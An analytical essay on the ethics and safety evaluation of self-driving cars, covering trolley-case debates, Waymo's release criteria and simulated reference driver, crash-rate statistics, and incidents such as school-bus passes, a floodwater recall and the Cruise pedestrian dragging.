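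One objection to trolley cases is that they won't happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice could usually avoid the dilemma, while a faster one would lack the control to choose. The stopping and swerving distances worked out earlier suggest there is a range in between. At 20 m/s, for example, a car with 20 metres left after its reaction time can steer round someone but cannot stop. A trolley case also needs another potential victim in the only escape path, which must be much rarer than being unable to stop in time.

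A fatal crash in 2018 supports Himmelreich's emphasis on ordinary driving. An experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) cites the crash as evidence that everyday situations can be as dangerous as extreme ones. Engineers should spend far more time on detecting pedestrians than on trolley cases, but they still need a rule for those cases because a large fleet will eventually encounter rare events.

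*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, goes further, arguing that the dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that tests of a car's knowledge of the road rules also test its common sense. That would probably prevent more injuries than any survey. Keeling agrees that trolley cases won't make cars better at avoiding harm, but says they are meant to test claims about what matters, such as the claim that only harm does. The motorcyclist case is a fair challenge to that claim even if no car ever encounters it.

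Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raise a different objection, that reasoning about risk is a different kind of thinking from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard formula for decisions under uncertainty, which tells the car to choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a possible state of the world, such as one in which the pedestrian steps out. The term cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to that state, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. Keeling argues that trolley cases help to set u, which the car needs no matter how uncertain it is about what will happen.

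The weight a car gives its passenger relative to a pedestrian affects everyday decisions as well as fatal dilemmas. Suppose swerving into a barrier would cause the passenger a harm of 0.1, and hitting a pedestrian would cause a harm of 0.5. If both people count equally, the car should swerve when the chance of hitting the pedestrian would otherwise exceed 20 percent. If the passenger counts double, the threshold rises to 40 percent.

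Keeling's reply is less successful on the fairness of risks. A car could either hit one particular person for certain or toss a coin to decide which of two people to hit. One person gets hit either way, so the formula scores both options the same unless the outcome includes the fairness of the toss. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include it, but a case with known results cannot show how much weight fairness deserves.

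Nyholm and Smids also object that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Keeling answers that a missing factor doesn't make the others irrelevant. This is correct, but one factor can change how much another matters. Saving five people may matter less if all five ran into the road and the person who would be hit instead was standing on the pavement. NC State (2025) describes such interactions in people's judgements of everyday traffic situations. Designers can't find them using cases that isolate one principle, so they also need cases that combine several.

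Himmelreich also doubts that engineers could put the answers into a car, since trolley cases suggest explicit rules while neural networks learn from data. Keeling agrees that this rules out algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs, but thinks the principles behind the cases can still guide design. He may be conceding too much, because developers can build such principles into rankings, rewards and preference pairs. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* suggests training cars to drive like people with practical wisdom (phronesis). This suits everyday judgement better than a list of dilemmas, but recordings of wise drivers will contain very few unavoidable crashes.

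Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, offers perhaps the most practical argument. She argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because the car has limited information and because of how tyres grip. In the simplified scooter case, a car that steers without braking hits at twice the speed of one that brakes. If harm grows with the square of the speed, swerving into one bystander does less total harm only when more than four people are ahead. Braking is therefore not always the better choice, but it is in most cases with a potential victim on each side.

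### Should public opinion set the rule?

Awad and colleagues argue that people will not accept self-driving cars until they accept the rules the cars follow. Himmelreich thinks that because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise between their values rather than a philosopher's answer. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance, but adds that a popular rule can still be immoral.

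Keeling has the better argument. A developer can use a survey to predict whether a rule will cause outrage, but the results cannot make the rule fair. The Moral Machine team concedes part of this in its reply to Bigman and Gray, suggesting that users' preference for high-status characters may reflect a bias they would not want a car to act on. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes how machine-learning researchers use moral dilemmas as benchmarks for "ethical" performance, which creates a real risk that a network that scored well by matching the Moral Machine's majorities would learn that bias too.

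Some researchers prefer to combine public intuitions with expert judgement, an approach that *Goodness behind a wheel* calls hybrid. Everyday driving may be a good place to start. Researchers at NC State found that people's leanings towards duty-based, utilitarian or virtue ethics did not change how they weighed factors in ordinary traffic situations, though the work still needs more diverse participants. People who disagree about principles may therefore agree on how a car should normally drive.

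Preferences also differ between countries. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia. The Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, had a stronger preference for women and a weaker one for humans over pets. People in richer countries with stronger institutions were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

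Developers could account for some of these differences. Li and Okhrin note that the Munich planner's ethical weights can follow regional guidelines, so a car could change them at a border, just as it adjusts to a new speed limit. Changing the weights by region is reasonable for choices that affect everyone alike, such as how much delay to accept for a small gain in safety.

Letting cars follow local preferences is much harder to justify when those preferences concern differences between people. Users in countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, with a correlation of about 0.4. A car that copied this preference would protect poor pedestrians least in the most unequal countries. A common minimum standard should therefore prohibit cars from ranking people by personal features, whatever local surveys find. Otherwise, a car taken from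 England to France could start giving more weight to women's lives on arrival.

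## Judging a system for release and correcting it in service

A company can rank a car's goals sensibly and still build a car that doesn't follow the ranking. In the United States, it is mostly the company itself that judges whether the car does so before it carries passengers without a driver. Waymo has published much of its evidence, including a written safety argument, simulated comparisons with an attentive human driver, and crash rates from the road. The results are good, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix, and one drove into a flood.

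### The safety case

Waymo writes a safety case, as the UN rules require of manufacturers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) follows UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires the case to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The paper defines Waymo's goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk" rather than of all risk, since some risk always remains.

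Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the 12 criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases new software. Six mainly concern engineering process: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, the handling of bugs, risk management and monitoring in the field. The other six concern driving:

- avoiding collisions when somebody else causes the danger
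- predicted collision rates, compared with those of human drivers
- improper stops, strandings and slowing that hold up traffic
- compliance with traffic rules
- behaviour near vulnerable road users
- situations that could cause severe injuries

Each of these 12 criteria has its own target, but the paper states that none takes priority over the others and that a single failing indicator seldom decides a release, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Senior staff weigh all 12 together, which resembles a weighted sum with unwritten weights. A release that holds up traffic less but does slightly worse around cyclists could therefore pass or fail depending on who is judging. It would be safer to set minimum safety standards for vulnerable road users and severe injuries that no gain elsewhere can offset.

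The specialists responsible for each method write reports, a steering committee makes a recommendation and a Safety Board decides whether to release the system. All of them work for Waymo. Waymo (2025) leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can see what the company measures but not what results it requires. Waymo acknowledges in the paper that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case that a system is safe enough to release.

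The board can attach limits to an approval, such as a gradual rollout, a maximum mileage or fewer miles in a city with harsher weather. Suppose engineers expect a new release to cause one serious injury every 10 million miles. Capping its first month at 500,000 miles limits the expected number of serious injuries that month to 0.05 and gives the engineers time to notice if their estimate was wrong.

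### A model of an attentive driver

For the collision-avoidance criterion, Waymo compares its car with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe this driver in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* as sober and already looking at the danger. No real person drives like that all the time, because everyone looks away now and then.

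The model sets the driver's response time with a straight line fitted to recordings of human drivers:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign to the point where the evidence is complete. In real traffic, there is often no clear moment to start timing. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains the solution, which is to start when events first contradict what the driver expected. Response time is a plus b times the ramp-up time. With illustrative values of 0.3 seconds for a and 0.5 for b, the driver responds after 0.8 seconds to a car that takes one second to drift into the lane, and after 0.4 seconds to a child who appears within 0.2 seconds.

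The model driver then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, much like the Japanese reference driver that *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also covers. The simulation also runs a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right and keeps the best of the three results, whereas a human has to pick one maneuver.

Before Waymo launched in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Almost half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In every group, the car had to do at least as well as the model driver on both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 10 percent. For a child the threshold is 1.5 percent, because the front of a car strikes a small body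 differently. The model driver also responds faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, where people have the least protection, which makes those tests harder to pass.

The car met a demanding standard. When Waymo's researchers put NIEON, the model that sets this standard, into reconstructed fatal crashes that another road user had started, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. But the test covers only conflicts that others start, and it excludes any later crash with a third vehicle after the car stops or changes lanes. It also omits some real situations. Of 419 simulated collisions from road testing, 106 had no equivalent in the scenario library, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

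A more serious limitation is that the model driver starts from the situation the car has already created, so the method can show how well a car escapes danger but not whether a careful driver would have got into it. Kusano and colleagues give an example, though they don't draw this conclusion. A new release braked early and hard for crossing pedestrians, where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated contacts, but the model driver's results also changed, because the car's new behaviour affected the point at which the model began its own manoeuvre. Waymo kept the new behaviour because it was more cautious.

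### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

At about 8:30 in the morning, a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she left by the door facing away from an approaching Waymo, went round the front of the car and crossed quickly behind a large SUV into the Waymo's path. The Waymo, which had no passengers, braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

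*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement from Waymo that its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

It comes from a small difference in when braking starts. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the car must have started braking about 3.6 metres before contact and the model human about 1.3 metres before. At 17 mph, the car covers the distance between those points in 0.3 seconds.

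NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles around. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The evidence doesn't establish whether the car was speeding in that zone, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that it probably was. The car had just turned left from a stop sign and could have accelerated from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the zone. At a gentle 1 m/s², that takes about 6 metres, roughly the distance between the end of the zone and the place where the car would have had to react.

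A lower speed would probably have prevented the collision, whether or not the car was speeding. The following values are assumptions chosen to reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds: the girl came into view 5.9 metres ahead, the car reacted in 0.3 seconds and the model human in 0.6, and both braked at 7 m/s².

| Speed when the girl appears | Waymo's car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
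| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

For any assumed reaction time from zero to half a second, the Waymo car would have stopped in time from about 16 mph. An ordinary attentive driver who had slowed to 12 mph beside the queue would have avoided the collision that the Waymo car had despite its faster reactions.

Waymo's comparison therefore supports its claim about reactions, but it doesn't answer NHTSA's question. A fairer reference driver would choose its own speed, based on how fast careful people drive past that school at drop-off time. They may well drive at 17 mph too, but somebody has to measure it. If the car was at fault, the fault lay in the rule that sets its speed past hidden pedestrians, or in the priority that rule had relative to making progress, and not in the car's perception or braking.

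### What 271 million miles show

Crash rates include the effects of speed choice because they count crashes regardless of how the danger arose. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
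| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Injury crashes were 93 percent lower for pedestrians, 86 percent lower for cyclists and 82 percent lower for motorcyclists. These figures include crashes regardless of fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo's researchers weight it towards the parts of each city where their cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. They also raise the human injury rate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74 percent, down from 82.

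The figure for serious injuries rests on only about three Waymo crashes, judging by the published rates, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 percent. Deaths are even rarer. Urtasun puts the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per 100 million miles, which would mean fewer than three over this distance, so nobody can yet work out a reliable death rate for Waymo.

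Waymo's staff did most of this analysis, using crash reports that federal rules require. They publish the report numbers so that others can repeat the calculation. Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, they had 86 and 90 percent fewer. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Quartz also reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge.

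The reduction also varied by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, from an expected 404 to 15. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, is consistent with this. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 percent, from 169 to 88, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those involving human drivers. The figures don't show which vehicle hit which. Some of these crashes may happen because a Waymo vehicle brakes hard for people ahead while a human driver is following too closely.

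Crash rates are also a poor measure of how safe the newest software is. Waymo's fleet now drives roughly 4 million miles a week. At that mileage, it would have about two serious-injury crashes a year. If a new release doubled that to four, it would take years to distinguish the increase from chance. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a school bus while children are boarding.

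### Finding the fault

When a car does something wrong, the fault may lie in a rule, in that rule's rank, in the car's perception or in what a human told it. An engineer can often tell which by replaying the recorded drive in a simulator with one thing changed. If the car behaves well once its perception data is corrected, perception was at fault. If it still misbehaves, the engineer can remove the penalty for delay. If the car then behaves better, this suggests that progress ranked too high, while no change suggests that the rule was missing or badly written. To test the human input, the engineer can replay the drive with a different human answer. The delay test may require retraining an end-to-end network, which has no separate penalty for delay to remove.

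### The school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo explains that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. That makes it a perception failure, but the car also lacked a rule for school buses whose signals it can't see. If such a bus is stationary, the car should assume that children are boarding until the bus moves.

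Similar cases followed in Austin. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November 2025. By 1 December, the school district had counted 20 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and it told CBS News that they had continued after the update (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for the same problem, but the violations continued.

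NHTSA says the defect could make cars pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. A car that slows or stops has evidently detected something, so the fault is most likely in the rule for when it may set off again, or in how it tracks the bus's signals while it waits. Neither Waymo nor the regulators have announced which.

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistance agent's mistake led a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on East Oltorf Street with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past.

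Remote assistance only advises the car, but in this case the advice overrode the car's correct decision to wait. Although the agent made the error, the design allowed the car to proceed on a single wrong response.

A calculation shows why the car should have given the answer less weight. Suppose agents answer this question wrongly 1 percent of the time. If the car's estimate that the signals were active was 50 percent, a "No" lowers it to 1 percent. If the estimate was already 95 percent, a "No" lowers it only to about 16 percent, which is far too high a risk with children on the road. The car could instead ask a second agent or wait a minute or two for the bus to leave. German law already requires a driverless car to refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, and the same principle should apply to information a supervisor provides.

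Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the agent replied. Austin recorded more than 10,000 human violations a year, according to Waymo's statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo says its cars do better than people around school buses. Its cars committed at least two dozen violations in about half a school year, or perhaps 50 in a full one, which is about 0.5 percent of the human total. The claim is true in Austin only if Waymo's cars account for more than about 0.5 percent of encounters with stopped buses, which can't be determined from the raw counts. Because human drivers break this rule so often, a network should not learn it by imitating them.

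The school district asked Waymo to suspend service for the few hours a day when buses were picking up and dropping off students, until the company could show that its fix worked. Waymo refused. The request seems a modest restriction when a child could be killed, though Waymo could argue that its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

### Water, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

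On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). The road had a 40 mph limit. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall report, the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*).

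If the car slowed because of the water, it had detected the water, and perception was not the whole problem. It may have misjudged the depth, had no rule that deep water means stop, or ranked that rule too low. The restriction to faster roads may be a clue, because one of Waymo's release criteria penalises improper stops, particularly near routes with high-speed traffic. That penalty is reasonable, but it could make a car less likely to stop in a 40 mph lane even when continuing is worse. This is only a guess, but an engineer could test it by replaying the event on a road with a 25 mph limit.

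Waymo's first response, on the day of the incident, was to tighten its weather limits and change its maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Keeping cars away from places that may flood is a good temporary measure because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first, but it fails when water collects somewhere unexpected.

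Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times by June 2026. Waymo took its cars off freeways and announced a recall. The remedy planned in June was to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, which suggests that perception was at least partly to blame. The cars later returned to freeways, but in November California barred them from its freeways after more had driven into active construction zones. Waymo then withdrew from all US freeways, a decision that was not entirely voluntary because it followed the ban.

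Waymo issued another recall in November after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* explains that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. A person would know that the officer was still there, but the car's perception system apparently did not keep track of this, so the car could not apply even a correct rule about obeying police.

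### Two other companies

The most serious failure of this kind involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The software had misread the impact as a collision with the side of the car and did not detect the person underneath. The car then followed a rule to pull over, which turned this perception error into a far worse injury. Pulling over is sensible after a minor crash, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But after hitting a person, the car should stay still until its software has located that person. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. The Waymo in Santa Monica stopped in its lane,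 and a remote agent called 911 before directing it to the kerb.

US regulators have also criticised Avride, another robotaxi developer, for "inappropriate assertiveness". Such driving usually suggests that the car gives too much weight to progress and too little to other people's space. But faulty perception can cause the same behaviour. A car that wrongly predicts that other drivers will give way will push into small gaps even if its priorities are right. Fixing one fault would do little to fix the other, so Avride has to find out which it has before changing any weights.

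The table gives the main fault in each case and the last reported position before December 2026.

| Case | Main fault | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, Atlanta and Austin | Rule for setting off again, or perception; human input on 12 January | NHTSA announced a review of the recall on 9 November; NTSB investigation open, with a result likely in early 2027 |
| Santa Monica | Possibly the rule for speed near hidden pedestrians, or its rank | NHTSA and NTSB investigations open |
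| San Antonio flood | Probably a rule or its rank | Temporary limits since 20 April; full remedy still in development in May |
| Closed freeway lanes | Perception, at least in part | California ban and US-wide withdrawal; remedy in development |
| Officer directing traffic | Perception | Waymo completed the update on 6 November |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Perception, then the rule for pulling over | Recall in 2023; General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024 |

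### Testing a fix

A developer starts by recreating the failure in simulation and checking that the old software fails there. If the old software passes, the simulation has left out whatever caused the problem, and a pass by the new software doesn't show that the problem is fixed. The developer then varies the scene to check that the fix works beyond East Oltorf Street. For the school bus, that means different angles, lanes, lighting and bus models, stop arms hidden behind trucks, and other drivers going past.

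The tests also need to include school buses with their signals off. Otherwise, a car that stops for every parked school bus would pass, even though it would block traffic unnecessarily.

Next, the developer reruns the whole scenario library, because a change that helps with buses may affect how the car treats delivery vans. Kusano and colleagues keep a fixed set of scenarios so that they can compare releases on the same tests. Their simulator gives slightly different results each time, so they ran the same software about ten times to measure the variation. Within a group of scenarios, the overall collision score usually varied by less than 1.5 percent of the number of scenarios, and the serious-injury score by less than 0.6 percent, so smaller differences between releases may be noise. They also repeat about 70 scenarios on a test track with dummies to check that the simulator doesn't undercount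 collisions.

Driving on public roads is the last test, and it produces evidence more slowly than one might expect. If a car handles n encounters without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000, a week without a violation shows only that the rate is below one in 1,000, which would still allow three violations a week. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a violation, or almost three school years. Simulation and staged trials with real buses therefore have to supply most of the evidence.

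This makes it hard to evaluate Waymo's latest claim, reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it has had no citations since March 2026. The claim is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police officer who acts on the recording. A better measure would be violations per encounter, taken from the cars' sensors and checked by someone outside the company. Waymo's release criteria already allow for success rates per encounter.

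NHTSA's review covers 2,895 vehicles and began about a year after Waymo installed the update. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA will examine whether the update solved the problem and what caused the later violations, since most of the reported incidents came after the remedy date. Regulators could avoid such delays by asking for a test plan along with the recall. The plan would list the scenarios the old software failed, how many encounters the new software must handle without a violation, and what restrictions apply until it has. In this case, Waymo's vehicles could have been required to remain stopped until the school bus drove away.
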